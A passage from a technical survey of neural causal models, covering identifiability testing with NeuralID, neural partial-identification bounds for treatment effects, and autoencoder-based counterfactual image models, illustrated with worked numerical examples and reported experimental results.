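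A variable without two-headed arrows forms a group by itself. These groups can be smaller than the c-components of modular training. In the graph X ↔ Z ↔ Y, all three variables belong to one c-component, but the groups are {X, Z} and {Z, Y}. The network for Z receives two noise variables, and the networks for X and Y share none. The graph fixes the inputs of every network, so training only adjusts the weights.

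An example from the 2022 paper concerns schools. X is 1 if a school uses a new textbook, and Y is 1 if its pupils have a high average grade. The textbook may affect grades, and a hidden confounder affects both, so the graph has an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed arrow between them. The NCM for this graph has a single noise variable u:

X = f_X(u), Y = f_Y(X, u)

One random number is enough, because the networks can divide the interval into pieces and behave differently on each. The true model in the example uses four random inputs, but network A in the table below matches it on every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability. Network B is a competing model.

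| Range of u | X | Y in network A | Y in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 to 0.16 | 1 | same as X | 1 |
| 0.16 to 0.20 | 1 | opposite of X | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.36 | 0 | opposite of X | opposite of X |
| 0.36 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, 80% of the schools with the textbook have high grades, compared with 20% of the schools without it. Yet both also predict that an experiment would show the textbook lowers grades. If all schools used it, 16% would have high grades, compared with 32% if none did.

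The schools that use the textbook and have low grades are those with u between 0.16 and 0.20. The probability that such a school would have had high grades without the textbook is 1 in network A and 0 in network B, even though the two networks have the same graph and give the same results for every possible experiment.

### Constraints on counterfactuals

A graph implies equalities between counterfactual probabilities as well as interventional ones. Xia and colleagues prove that every NCM built on the graph satisfies all of these equalities. They use a casino example to show that a model can satisfy the interventional equalities and still violate a counterfactual one.

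The casino has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Every day it gives one machine a good payout (a 60% chance of winning), one an average payout (40%) and one a bad payout (20%). A data scientist suspects that the casino uses each customer's mood to predict which machine they will choose, and gives that machine the average payout. In the data scientist's model, each machine is equally likely to be chosen, the good payout goes to the next machine up, with 0 following 2, and the bad payout goes to the remaining machine.

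Customers in this model win 40% of the time, whichever machine they choose. Write Y₀ for the result a customer would have had at machine 0. If somebody sent all customers to machine 0, a third of them would find the average payout there, a third the bad one and a third the good one, so

P(Y₀ = 1) = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4

Setting X gives the same result as observing it, as in the graph X → Y without a hidden confounder. But customers who chose machine 2 would have won at machine 0 with probability 0.6, because machine 0 follows machine 2 in the circle. The graph X → Y rules this out, because in it a customer's choice is independent of the noise that affects winning, so P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 2) must equal P(Y₀ = 1), which is 0.4. An NCM built on X → Y has independent noise in its two networks, so it cannot reproduce the data scientist's model.

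Xia and colleagues also prove that the networks can still represent the true system under these constraints. For any SCM over variables with finitely many values, some NCM with the same graph has exactly the same distributions on all three layers. The proof starts from an earlier theorem that an SCM with finitely many noise values can reproduce all three layers. One network converts the uniform noise into those values by cutting the interval into pieces of the right length, as in the table above. A second network computes the mechanism from them.

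Models without hidden confounders, such as CausalGAN, lack this expressiveness. If such a model has an arrow from X to Y, it can fit data from the common-cause coin model only by making Y copy X, so it predicts the wrong effect of setting X.

Together, the two results imply that a query is identifiable among NCMs exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with the same graph. The argument is the same one that extended the hierarchy theorem to networks, restricted to a single graph. If a query is identifiable, any NCM that fits the data therefore gives the correct answer.

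### Searching for a disagreement

This equivalence turns identifiability into an optimisation problem. The procedure, NeuralID, takes a query, a graph and one or more datasets:

1. Build an NCM from the graph.
2. Among all weights that reproduce every dataset, find those that make the query as small as possible.
3. Under the same condition, find the weights that make it as large as possible.
4. If the two answers are equal, return the value. Otherwise, report that the query is not identifiable.

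Every other NCM that fits the data gives an answer between these two extremes, so if the extremes are equal, all the models give the same answer. For the schools that use the textbook and have low grades, the searches would find a minimum of 0, as in network B, and a maximum of 1, as in network A, so NeuralID would report failure. In the diet study, the minimum and maximum would be 21.1% and 64.8% if the data included only diet and blood pressure, and both would be 46.9% if the data also included sodium.

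With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, NeuralID returns a value if and only if the query is identifiable, and any value it returns is correct. Xia and colleagues concluded in 2021 that deep learning could in theory be as powerful as the do-calculus in deciding identifiability.

### The training loss

No network reproduces a finite dataset exactly, so in practice the training loss combines the fit to the data with the push on the query:

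Σ_k D_P(model_k, data_k) ± λ · D_Q

The sum runs over the datasets. If dataset k comes from an experiment that set X to 1, the NCM also generates its samples with X set to 1, and D_P measures how far they are from the real ones. In the adversarial version, GAN-NCM, a critic network measures this difference. Xia and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN to avoid mode collapse. They used one critic for all the datasets, with an extra input that identifies the dataset.

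D_Q depends on the query. For P(Y = 1), each sample contributes −log y in the run that maximises the query and −log(1 − y) in the run that minimises it, where y is the network's output between 0 and 1. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and falls exponentially to 0.00001 over 1,000 passes through the data. The two models' answers therefore move apart early in training, and later the fit to the data matters more. If the query is identifiable, the models cannot both fit the data and keep different answers, so the gap closes; otherwise they can, and the gap can remain.

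The 2021 paper used maximum likelihood instead. In this version, MLE-NCM, each network outputs probabilities, and averaging over many draws of the shared noise gives the likelihood of a data point. Training on likelihoods uses small datasets more efficiently than training against a critic. But MLE-NCM has to compute a likelihood for every value of every variable, and the number of values doubles with each binary dimension, while GAN-NCM only needs to draw samples.

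### Rejection sampling

For counterfactual queries, NCMs perform the abduction step by rejection sampling, keeping only the noise draws that reproduce the evidence. They then rerun the network under the intervention with each retained draw. The estimated probability is the share of retained draws that produce the outcome of interest.

This is simple, but it can be slow. In the textbook example, only 4% of draws give a school with the textbook and low grades, so it takes about 25 attempts to get a usable one. Evidence on 16 binary variables has 65,536 possible combinations, and drawing a rare one could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

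Rejection sampling covers more queries than the usual form of abduction, action and prediction, which conditions on real observations and then applies one intervention. To find the probability that a patient would survive with a drug and die without it, we run the same noise through the network twice, once with the drug and once without. Nested queries work similarly. Suppose X affects Y directly and through a mediator W, and we want to know the outcome if X were 1 but W kept the value it would have had under X = 0. We compute W with X set to 0, then use the same noise to compute Y with X set to 1 and W set to that value. A formula-based approach would have to rewrite the query as a sum over all values of W, which is slow and adds an estimation error for every term.

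### Eight graphs with one query

Xia and colleagues first tested the procedure in 2021 with MLE-NCM on eight small graphs. The query was the average treatment effect, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), and the data were purely observational.

The effect is identifiable in four of the graphs: the back-door graph, in which a recorded variable affects both X and Y; the front-door graph; the napkin graph; and the "M" graph, in which a recorded variable shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y. It is not identifiable in the other four, which include the "bow" (the graph of the textbook example) and the instrumental-variable graph, which adds a recorded cause of X to the bow.

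Two trained models never agree exactly, so the test needs a tolerance, and the paper used 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. In the identifiable cases, classification became more accurate as the gap between the two models slowly shrank towards zero over 3,000 passes through the data. In the other four graphs, the gap grew quickly and stayed wide. Accuracy on these graphs was high throughout, and perfect for the bow and the instrumental-variable graph.

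The paper also compared the NCM's estimated effects in the four identifiable cases with those of an ordinary generative model, which treats P(y | do(x)) as P(y | x). Both models fitted the observational data better as the sample grew, but the ordinary model learned the correct effect only in the M graph, where the two probabilities are equal. The NCM was competitive with weighted empirical risk minimisation, a statistical method that estimates the effect directly and generates no samples.

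### Thirty-two counterfactual settings

The 2022 tests combined four graphs, four queries and two kinds of input, either observational data alone or observational data plus an experiment on X. The graphs are common in research on fairness and mediation, and the queries were:

- the average treatment effect,
- the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the same difference among units that in fact had X = 1,
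- the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing X from 0 to 1 while the mediator keeps the value it would have had under X = 0,
- the counterfactual direct effect, a version of the direct effect for units that in fact had X = 1.

Xia and colleagues generated the true models at random so the results would not depend on one convenient choice of mechanism. Each setting had 20 trials with 10,000 data points, and the tolerance was 0.05. All variables were binary except the recorded covariate Z, a vector of 1 or 16 binary values. At least four settings were identifiable only because of the experimental data.

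GAN-NCM classified the settings more accurately than MLE-NCM on average. MLE-NCM was slightly better when the query was identifiable but much worse when it was not, because its two models often converged on the same answer anyway. Wrongly treating a query as identifiable is the more dangerous error, since the user receives a number that the data do not support.

It also happened with a plain average treatment effect. In a graph that combines the arrows of the back-door and M graphs, the effect is not identifiable, but the gap between the two MLE-NCM models closed during training. The gap between the GAN-NCM models stayed wide with both 1 and 16 dimensions. Xia and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood training more easily fits a correlation between X and Y through the arrow from X to Y than through shared noise, and so treats the graph as a simple back-door case. They base this on their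 experiments and offer no theory for it.

For the identifiable queries, they then trained single models on 1,000 to 100,000 data points. With enough data, GAN-NCM's mean absolute error was consistently below 0.05 in both 1 and 16 dimensions. MLE-NCM was often more accurate in one dimension but could not handle 16. The experiments took roughly 10,000 GPU hours in total, for problems with a handful of variables.

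### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorems require the correct graph, and NeuralID cannot detect a wrong one from observational data like those in the textbook example. If an analyst overlooks the hidden confounder and draws only the arrow from X to Y, every NCM that has this graph and fits the data gives an 80% chance of high grades with the textbook and a 20% chance without it. The minimising and maximising runs therefore agree, and NeuralID reports an identifiable gain of 60 percentage points, when the true effect is a loss of 16 points. Experimental data on X would expose the mistake, because no NCM with that graph could fit both datasets.

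Even with the right graph, agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Two models that fit the data well but disagree are themselves the evidence that the query is not identifiable, whereas agreement may only mean that the optimiser failed to find the models that disagree, as happened with MLE-NCM. The tolerance does not help with this. Xia and colleagues recommend choosing it from problems whose answer is known, but those problems may differ from the one at hand.

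The theorems also assume that every combination of values has positive probability. In the 16-dimensional tests, Z alone had 65,536 possible values but the sample had only 10,000 points, so the experimenters dropped this assumption. The gaps were generally wider in these tests, and GAN-NCM more often misclassified identifiable queries as non-identifiable. The proofs cover only variables with finitely many values. Xia and colleagues suggest normalising flows or autoencoders for continuous data, but the expressiveness proof does not automatically extend to these.

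For an interventional query with a known graph, the do-calculus decides identifiability exactly and needs no data or training. An analyst could use it first and then train a single NCM to estimate the answer, which would avoid the unreliable comparison of two models. The case for NeuralID is stronger for counterfactual queries with hidden confounders and several datasets. Symbolic methods can also decide whether many of these queries are identifiable, but according to the 2022 paper, no general method existed for estimating the answers.

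### Neural causal abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, acknowledge that NCMs are hard to optimise in high dimensions and that raw data such as pixels are often not the variables of interest. They add that nobody can draw a complete causal graph over the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 image. They therefore group the low-level variables into clusters and train the NCM on them.

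In one example, a nutrition study records the carbohydrates, fat and protein in each dish, and a scientist wants to replace the three with a single variable, calories. With C, F and P in grams, this is 4C + 9F + 4P. The graph needs only one node for this cluster of three nutrients. An arrow connects two clusters if it connects any of their members in the full graph, and the same rule applies to two-headed arrows.

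Merging values is safe only if they have the same effects. Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition requires that any two low-level states with the same high-level value lead to the same high-level results for every setting of the noise. Total cholesterol violates this condition in their example. High LDL cholesterol with low HDL leads to heart disease with probability 0.9, and low LDL with high HDL leads to it with probability 0.1. Both states have the same total, so a model that uses only total cholesterol can't be right about both. In this simplified example, the difference between LDL and HDL would work as a summary, but seeing that requires knowing the mechanism of the disease. Calories would fail in the same way if body mass depended mainly on protein.

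If the condition holds, a query about the original variables is identifiable from the cluster graph exactly when its high-level version is. NeuralID can therefore run on the clusters without modification. Whether it succeeds may depend on which variables the analyst keeps. In one example, a cancer drug is given in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only them. Of the patients who take both, 85% recover, but if everybody took both, only 50% would.

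Suppose the researchers merge the doses into one treatment variable and drop wealth as irrelevant. Wealth then becomes a hidden confounder, and two models that fit the data put recovery under treatment at 95% and 29%. If they keep wealth as a third variable, the back-door adjustment applies:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

Here half the population is wealthy, and 90% of wealthy and 10% of other treated patients recover.

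Images have too many possible pixel combinations for anyone to list which ones to merge. Xia and Bareinboim propose a representational NCM, in which additional networks learn to encode each cluster and the NCM works with the codes. Without further knowledge of the mechanisms, only a one-to-one encoding is sure to satisfy the invariance condition. Such a code can be easier to train on than pixels, but it has to distinguish just as many images. In a follow-up paper, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), they study encodings that lose information.

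In *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024), Pan and Bareinboim used NCMs to estimate how a photograph would look if one of its features were different. Their augmented SCM contains labeled features, such as a person's age and hair colour, and a further mechanism that produces the image from these features and from unobserved factors. They prove that images and labels do not determine the counterfactual image, even when the causal graph is also known. They therefore settle for a weaker goal, in which the user chooses the features that matter and the method keeps those consistent between the original and the edited image.

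## Generative models that return bounds instead of a single answer

When a query is not identifiable, NeuralID reports failure and ID-GEN returns no answer. But the data and the graph usually rule out many answers, and partial identification computes the range that remains. That range can be enough to make a decision. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects with Implicit Generative Models* (Balazadeh, Syrgkanis and Krishnan, 2022) gives the example of an oncologist, who can justify prescribing a drug without knowing its exact effect if the drug reliably lowers the risk that the cancer progresses.

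### Bounds for two binary variables

Suppose X records whether a patient takes a drug and Y records whether the patient recovers. A hidden confounder affects both. In the data, 60% of patients take the drug, and half of them recover. We want to know P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the share of patients who would recover if everybody took the drug.

The patients who take the drug already show what happens to them under X = 1. Those who recover make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the population. Nobody has seen how the other 40% would do with the drug. If q is the share of them who would recover, then

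P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Without a hidden confounder, q would be 0.5, the same as among the patients who take the drug. But a hidden confounder can make the two groups differ in any way, so q can be anything from 0 to 1, and the answer lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is guaranteed to contain the answer, because each end is the answer under some model that fits the data. Let u be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let a patient take the drug (X = 1) when u is below 0.6. In the lower model, a patient with the drug recovers only if u is below 0.3. In the upper model, a patient with the drug also recovers if u is 0.6 or more. The two models produce the same data because they differ only in what the drug would do for patients who don't take it.

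The width of the interval, 0.4, is the share of patients who do not take the drug, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Similarly, the interval for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) has width 0.6, the share who take the drug. The interval for the average treatment effect has width 1 and always contains zero, so data on X and Y alone can never show whether the drug helps or harms on average.

An instrument can narrow the range. It is a recorded variable that influences X, affects Y only through X and shares no hidden cause with Y. Suppose a clinic sends a reminder to a random half of its patients. Of those reminded, 90% take the drug, and 40% both take it and recover. Of the others, 30% take the drug, and 20% both take it and recover. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug would be between 0.4 and 0.5 in the reminded half, and between 0.2 and 0.9 in the other half. Since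 the clinic chose at random, this rate is the same in both halves, so it must lie between 0.4 and 0.5.

### From response types to networks

Exact methods exist for small discrete problems. Each patient in the drug example belongs to one of four response types: recovers either way, recovers in neither case, recovers only with the drug, or recovers only without it. The two values of X split these into eight kinds of patient, whose shares are unknown. The data fix certain sums of these shares, and the query is another such sum. A linear programme finds its smallest and largest values, an approach Balke and Pearl used for instrumental variables in the 1990s. Other graphs lead to polynomial programmes, which a solver called Autobounds can handle. But the number of response types grows quickly with the number of variables and values, and a continuous variable has infinitely many.

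A generative network replaces the list of types with its weights θ. The task is then to find

min and max over θ of Q(M_θ), subject to d(P_θ, P_n) ≤ α

Here Q is the query, M_θ is a network wired according to the causal graph, and d measures how far the network's distribution P_θ is from the sample P_n. NeuralID solves almost the same two problems, but only to check whether the answers agree. The interval becomes too wide if the tolerance α is too large, and too narrow if the optimiser misses the extreme models, in which case it may exclude the true value of Q.

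### Continuous treatments

Balazadeh and colleagues found that this optimisation can fail badly when the treatment is a continuous dose. Suppose the query compares the average outcome at doses of 2 and −2. Hardly any units in the sample have exactly these doses, so a flexible network can add a spike to the response curve at each dose without fitting the data noticeably worse. The bounds then become very wide, even when the effect is identifiable.

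Balazadeh and colleagues therefore optimise the average slope of the response curve. The difference in response between two doses equals the integral of the slope between them, so the average slope over that interval is the treatment effect divided by the interval's length. A spike in the curve at the upper dose still raises this average, so they average over a wider range of doses, where the curve's fall after the spike offsets its rise. Giving more weight to doses outside the original interval makes the curve smoother but moves the objective further from the effect of interest.

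The method measures fit with the Sinkhorn divergence, which approximates the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. The Sinkhorn divergence is differentiable, so the generator can train without a discriminator. The method first trains the generator for fit alone until the divergence settles, takes that value as α, and then adds the causal term.

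On synthetic data with 5,000 samples, this method gave tighter and more stable bounds than a GAN that optimised the effect directly, and the GAN's bounds sometimes missed the true effect. The proof that the bounds are tight covers only linear models and assumes the true system is a network of the kind being trained.

Padh, Zeitler and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Causal Programming for Bounding Treatment Effects*, restrict the response curves from the start. They write each unit's curve as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions:

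f(x) = θ_1 ψ_1(x) + … + θ_K ψ_K(x)

The weights θ vary from unit to unit and may depend on the hidden confounder. In the versions for instruments and mediators, the method needs only the mean and covariance of θ, so the analyst does not have to specify the confounder's full distribution. The basis deliberately limits how Y can depend on its noise, because without any limit the bounds are provably vacuous. A doctor may know that a dose-response curve has at most one inflection point, and the basis can express this.

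The basis-function method can give wrong bounds if its basis cannot represent the true function. When Balazadeh and colleagues compared it with their own method, it gave tighter bounds on a linear instrument problem, but on a nonlinear one its bounds missed the true curve. They ran the basis-function method with its default settings, so a better-chosen basis might have done better.

### When the bounds converge to the right values

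*Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, 2024) extends the theory of NCMs from discrete to continuous and mixed data. Tan and colleagues study when the bounds are consistent, meaning that they approach the correct values as the sample grows, and give an example in which they do not.

The example has a recorded covariate Z, a binary treatment T and an outcome Y, with no hidden confounder, so the effect is identifiable. In the true model, Z is −1 or 0 with equal probability. At Z = −1, the treatment raises Y by 1. At Z = 0, the average outcome is 3/5 with treatment and 1/3 without, a difference of 4/15. The average treatment effect is

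1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 4/15 = 19/30, or about 0.63

A rival model splits the units at Z = 0 into two equal groups, one at 0 and one at a tiny positive value δ. In the group at 0, half the units receive treatment and the average outcome is 0. In the group at δ, three quarters receive treatment and the average outcome is 1. Treatment has no effect in either group, so the average outcome across the two groups would be 1/2 if every unit were treated.

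As δ shrinks, the rival's data become indistinguishable from the true model's data. Near zero, 3/5 of the treated units and 1/3 of the untreated units belong to the group at δ, which reproduces the two averages. But the rival's effect stays at 1/2, because a difference in Z too small to show up in the fit acts as a confounder. A network that can distinguish such close values of Z can therefore return a wide interval for an identifiable effect, however large the sample.

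The rival needs a very steep mechanism, because Y rises by 1 while Z rises by only δ. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Requiring this of the mechanisms during training rules out every rival with δ below 1/L.

With this limit, Tan and colleagues prove consistency for interventional averages. The theorem requires the correct graph, bounded variables, Lipschitz mechanisms and noise distributions without pathological shapes. Network size must grow with the sample, and the tolerance must shrink at a suitable rate. Asymptotically, the estimated minimum lies between the sharp lower bound for a slightly larger L and the true effect. It need not converge to a single value, but it converges to the true effect if that effect is identifiable. The analyst still has to choose L, and too small a value may exclude the true model.

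Tan and colleagues also ran two instrumental-variable tests with 5,000 samples each. In the binary test, the true effect was −0.31 and the sharp bounds were −0.45 and −0.04. Autobounds returned −0.45 and −0.05, and the network returned −0.49 and 0.05. The network's interval was slightly too wide and included zero, so it left open whether the treatment had any effect. In the other test, where every variable except the treatment was continuous, the true effect was 3. The network returned bounds of 2.49 and 3.24. Autobounds, which had to discretize the variables, returned 1.40 and 3.48.

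### Counterfactuals with continuous outcomes

Limiting steepness does much less for counterfactual queries. Suppose X is randomised, and Y follows a standard normal distribution under both X = 0 and X = 1. For a unit with X = 0 and Y = 2, we ask what Y would have been under X = 1. Let U_1 and U_2 be independent standard normal noise, and consider the models

Y = U_1 if X = 0, and Y = U_1 cos θ + U_2 sin θ if X = 1

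The data and the results of all experiments are the same for every angle θ, but the expected counterfactual outcome for this unit is 2 cos θ, which ranges from −2 to 2. All these mechanisms are linear in the noise and equally steep, so a Lipschitz limit either allows all of them or excludes all of them.

If the mechanisms may also be discontinuous, the unit's counterfactual outcome can be any number c. In the model where Y equals U_1 whatever X is, we can swap the outcomes under X = 1 of units in a narrow band around 2 with those of units in an equally probable band around c. This leaves the distribution of Y unchanged but makes this unit's counterfactual outcome c. The bounds then cover the whole range of Y and carry no information about the unit.

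Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) proposed a curvature sensitivity model for counterfactuals with continuous outcomes. In a sensitivity model, the analyst limits a property that the data cannot reveal, here a curvature, and examines how relaxing that limit widens the bounds.

### Extrapolating to a perfect fit

Even for discrete data, where the theory is simplest, the bounds are hard to compute in practice. They are defined for models that fit the data exactly, but training becomes unreliable as the required fit gets closer. In *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026) instead train models that fit slightly less well and extrapolate from them to an exact fit.

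Their loss is the misfit plus λ times the causal effect. A positive λ pushes the effect down towards its lower bound, and a negative λ pushes it up. In the drug example, let p be the model's share of patients who take the drug and recover, and suppose the misfit is c(p − 0.3)². At the lower end, where q = 0, the query equals p. Minimising c(p − 0.3)² + λp gives

p = 0.3 − λ/(2c)

The error in the bound is proportional to λ, so a straight line through the results for a few values of λ gives 0.3 at λ = 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same linear pattern holds more generally near λ = 0 if the trained solutions vary smoothly with λ. They use four values of λ on each side, with magnitudes from 0.005 to 0.020. They also compute the probability of every combination of values directly, whereas the earlier methods compared samples.

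In one problem with a three-valued instrument, the true bounds were −0.427 and 0.361. The trained models gave about −0.450 and 0.388 without extrapolation, and −0.430 and 0.363 with it. The table shows the average absolute error of the upper and lower bounds over ten datasets per problem. NeuralPartialID is the method of Tan and colleagues, and Balazadeh and colleagues had also used the GAN method for comparison.

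| Problem | Autobounds | GAN method | NeuralPartialID | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, binary | 0 / 0 | 0.135 / 0.087 | 0.105 / 0.159 | 0.020 / 0.011 |
| Instrument, three values | 0 / 0 | 0.154 / 0.125 | 0.191 / 0.162 | 0.018 / 0.010 |
| Instrument with a proxy variable | 0.033 / 0.020 | 0.093 / 0.107 | 0.067 / 0.077 | 0.032 / 0.026 |
| Instrument with a mediator | 0.136 / 0.171 | 0.056 / 0.037 | 0.128 / 0.099 | 0.020 / 0.021 |

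Extrapolation was far more accurate than the other neural methods, but the exact solver is the better choice for the two simplest problems. The network is most useful on the mediator graph, where Autobounds did not fully converge. Absolute errors do not measure how often an interval was too narrow, which is a more dangerous mistake than making it too wide. The method works only for discrete variables.

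### Whether more data would help

An interval computed from a finite sample is wide both because the query is not identifiable and because the sample leaves the distribution uncertain. More data shrinks only the sampling uncertainty. Rahman and colleagues separate these two sources of width in their 2026 paper on causal decisions.

They start from a confidence set, a collection of distributions that contains the true one with high probability, and compute the bounds for each distribution in it. Suppose that in the drug example, the share of patients who take the drug ranges from 0.57 to 0.63 across the confidence set, and the share who take it and recover ranges from 0.27 to 0.33. The lower bound then lies between 0.27 and 0.33, and the upper bound between 0.64 and 0.76. Every distribution in the set allows the values from 0.33 to 0.64, so more data of the same kind will probably not exclude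 them, but it might exclude the values from 0.27 to 0.33 and from 0.64 to 0.76.

This leads to a rule for choosing between two actions. If the whole range of effects lies on one side of zero, the analyst can decide. If zero lies in the inner region, which all the distributions share, the analyst should measure further variables, such as an instrument. Otherwise, the analyst should collect more data.

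In a simulation with 1,000 samples of X and Y, existing methods put the average treatment effect between about −0.35 and 0.64. The inner region ran from −0.26 to 0.56, so another variable was needed under the rule. This was predictable because the interval always contains zero without an instrument. Adding an instrument changed the inner region to between 0.02 and 0.44. With a second instrument and 10,000 samples, the whole range was above zero at 90% confidence.

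Rahman and colleagues also applied the method to 92,000 family records to estimate how having more than two children affects whether a mother works. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 92,000, the combined width of the outer regions for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) fell from 0.16 to 0.04, but the inner region still ran from 0.14 to 0.87. They then used whether the first two children were the same sex as an instrument, because parents are more likely to have a third child when they are. With only 2,000 records, this narrowed the inner region for the average treatment effect from [−0.57, 0.36] to [−0.33, 0.22]. They interpret this as suggesting a negative effect, in line with an earlier estimate of −0.12, but the interval still contains zero.

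The algorithm tries only about 100 distributions from the confidence set. Leaving some out can make the inner region too large, because fewer intervals have to overlap. This may discourage users from collecting data that would have helped.

### A posterior instead of two bounds

*Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, Chen and Bareinboim, 2026) computes a probability distribution over treatment effects. One of its examples shows how misleading confounded data can be. In this example, U is hidden, X = −U/2 and Y = −X² + U². Since U = −2X in the data, every observed point satisfies Y = 3X², and the outcome seems to improve as X moves away from zero. But if X is set to x, the average outcome is 1 − x², which falls as x moves away from zero. A model with Y = ¾U², in which X has no effect on Y, fits the same data.

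Zhang and colleagues' model divides the population into a finite number of hidden types, each with its own response curve. The prior for each curve is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that favours smooth ones. The effect of a treatment is the average of the curves, weighted by how common the types are. They prove that with enough types, such models can approximate the observational distribution and treatment effects of any system with the same causal ordering.

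They scored the posterior on interventional data, where a lower score is better. On the example above, it scored 371, compared with 812 for an ordinary Gaussian process. On two of the other three synthetic problems the improvement was small, for instance from 213 to 205. The ordinary process ignores confounding, so it is a weak baseline, and the paper's table of scores includes no bounding method. As with the coin models, the posterior depends on how the prior weights models that fit equally well, so an effect with low posterior probability may still be compatible with the data. The minimum and maximum do not depend on these weights.

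### Sets of images

Lower and upper bounds make little sense for a picture, so Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, train several generators that fit the same photographs but respond differently to an intervention. Each is an autoencoder in which a discrete cluster variable represents the hidden confounder. An extra loss term, weighted by γ, rewards uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to. Chen and colleagues prove that, under local smoothness conditions, a small increase in γ changes the interventional images in proportion to γ, while the training loss without the extra term rises only with γ².

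One test used handwritten zeros and ones on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that affects both digit and colour. Setting the digit to one should make 60% of backgrounds blue, but the data alone are consistent with anything from 42% to 88%. Pan and Bareinboim's earlier image model gave about 62% in every run, so restarting it from different random weights did not reveal the ambiguity. With γ at 0, 1, 10 and 100, the new generators gave 61%, 56%, 54% and 83%.

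These values cover much of the permitted range but do not reach its ends, and Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that they will. Some of the variety may come from a poorer fit, since the typical error in the joint probabilities of digit and colour varied from 0.007 to 0.052 across the values of γ. On chest x-rays, the generators' average FID against unconfounded images was 284, compared with 355 for an ordinary autoencoder and 408 for Pan and Bareinboim's model. All three scores are high, so even the best images were far from the real x-rays.

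## Autoencoder models: deep structural causal models and VACA

Neural causal models perform abduction by rejection sampling, which is impractical for images. Autoencoder models instead train a second network, the encoder, to estimate the noise from the image. They also assume no hidden confounders. Under this assumption, the causal graph identifies every interventional query, but it does not identify the counterfactuals these models are mainly built to answer.

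### An encoder as the abduction step

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates data from a latent code z, a short list of numbers drawn from a fixed distribution P(z), usually a standard normal. A decoder turns the code into a distribution over data points x. In a causal model, the decoder also receives the values pa of the parents of x, such as the patient's age if x is a brain scan. Computing the likelihood of x would require averaging over all possible codes, which is intractable. The encoder avoids this by proposing codes that could plausibly have produced x. The two networks then maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

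log p(x | pa) ≥ E_Q[log p(x | z, pa)] − KL(Q(z | x, pa) ‖ P(z))

Here p(x | pa) is the model's probability density for x when the parents have the values pa, and p(x | z, pa) is the decoder's density for x given those values and a code z. Q(z | x, pa) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and E_Q is an average over codes drawn from it. The first term is higher when the decoder can reconstruct x from the codes. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and P(z), which penalises codes that carry a lot of information about x.

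The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between Q(z | x, pa) and P(z | x, pa), the distribution of the code given the observation. Abduction requires P(z | x, pa), and training pushes the encoder towards it. However, the trained decoder defines P(z | x, pa), so even a perfect encoder recovers only the noise of the learned model.

### Three kinds of mechanism

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) combines encoders of this kind with two other ways of inferring noise. Each variable can have its own kind of mechanism.

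An invertible explicit mechanism is a normalising flow. It is called "explicit" because it has an exact likelihood to train on. Pawlowski and colleagues use flows for single numbers such as age or brain volume. Flows are computationally demanding for images because every intermediate step needs as many dimensions as the image.

An amortised explicit mechanism is a VAE trained on the lower bound above. It is amortised because one encoder, trained once, performs abduction for every data point, without a separate search for each.

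An amortised implicit mechanism is a conditional GAN with an encoder, and it has no likelihood. The discriminator receives the parents and either a real image with its encoded noise or a generated image with the noise that produced it. The encoder and generator are trained to make the two cases indistinguishable. Pawlowski and colleagues did not test this kind of mechanism, but they report that Dash and Sharma later repeated their digit experiment with it and obtained comparable results.

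For a variable with several categories, such as a diagnosis, the paper proposes a Gumbel–max mechanism. A network computes a score for each category from the variable's parents. The mechanism then adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the category with the highest total. Given an observed category, an exact formula gives samples of the noise that could have produced it.

This makes the counterfactual computable but not identifiable. In both the no-effect and flipping coin models, Y is a fair coin whatever the value of X, so a Gumbel–max mechanism fitted to either would have the same scores under X = 0 and X = 1. The same noise then produces the same category, so the mechanism always gives the no-effect model's answer, although no data favour that model over the other.

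### The latent code and the residual

A code of 16 or 100 numbers cannot hold every detail of an image, and VAE decoders tend to produce blurry pictures. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore split the noise of an image into the latent code z, for its high-level structure, and a residual u with one value per pixel:

x = μ(z, pa) + σ(z, pa) · u

The decoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel, and u is standard normal noise. For abduction, one draws z from the encoder and then solves for the residual, u = (x − μ(z, pa)) / σ(z, pa). For prediction, one runs the decoder with the same z and u but with new parent values pa′. If σ is constant, as in the paper's experiments, the counterfactual image simplifies to

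x′ = x + μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa)

The counterfactual image thus keeps the detail of the original and takes only the change from the decoder. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200, and the decoder predicts 190 for the patient's real age and 170 for a higher age. Adding the residual of 10 to the second prediction gives a counterfactual brightness of 180.

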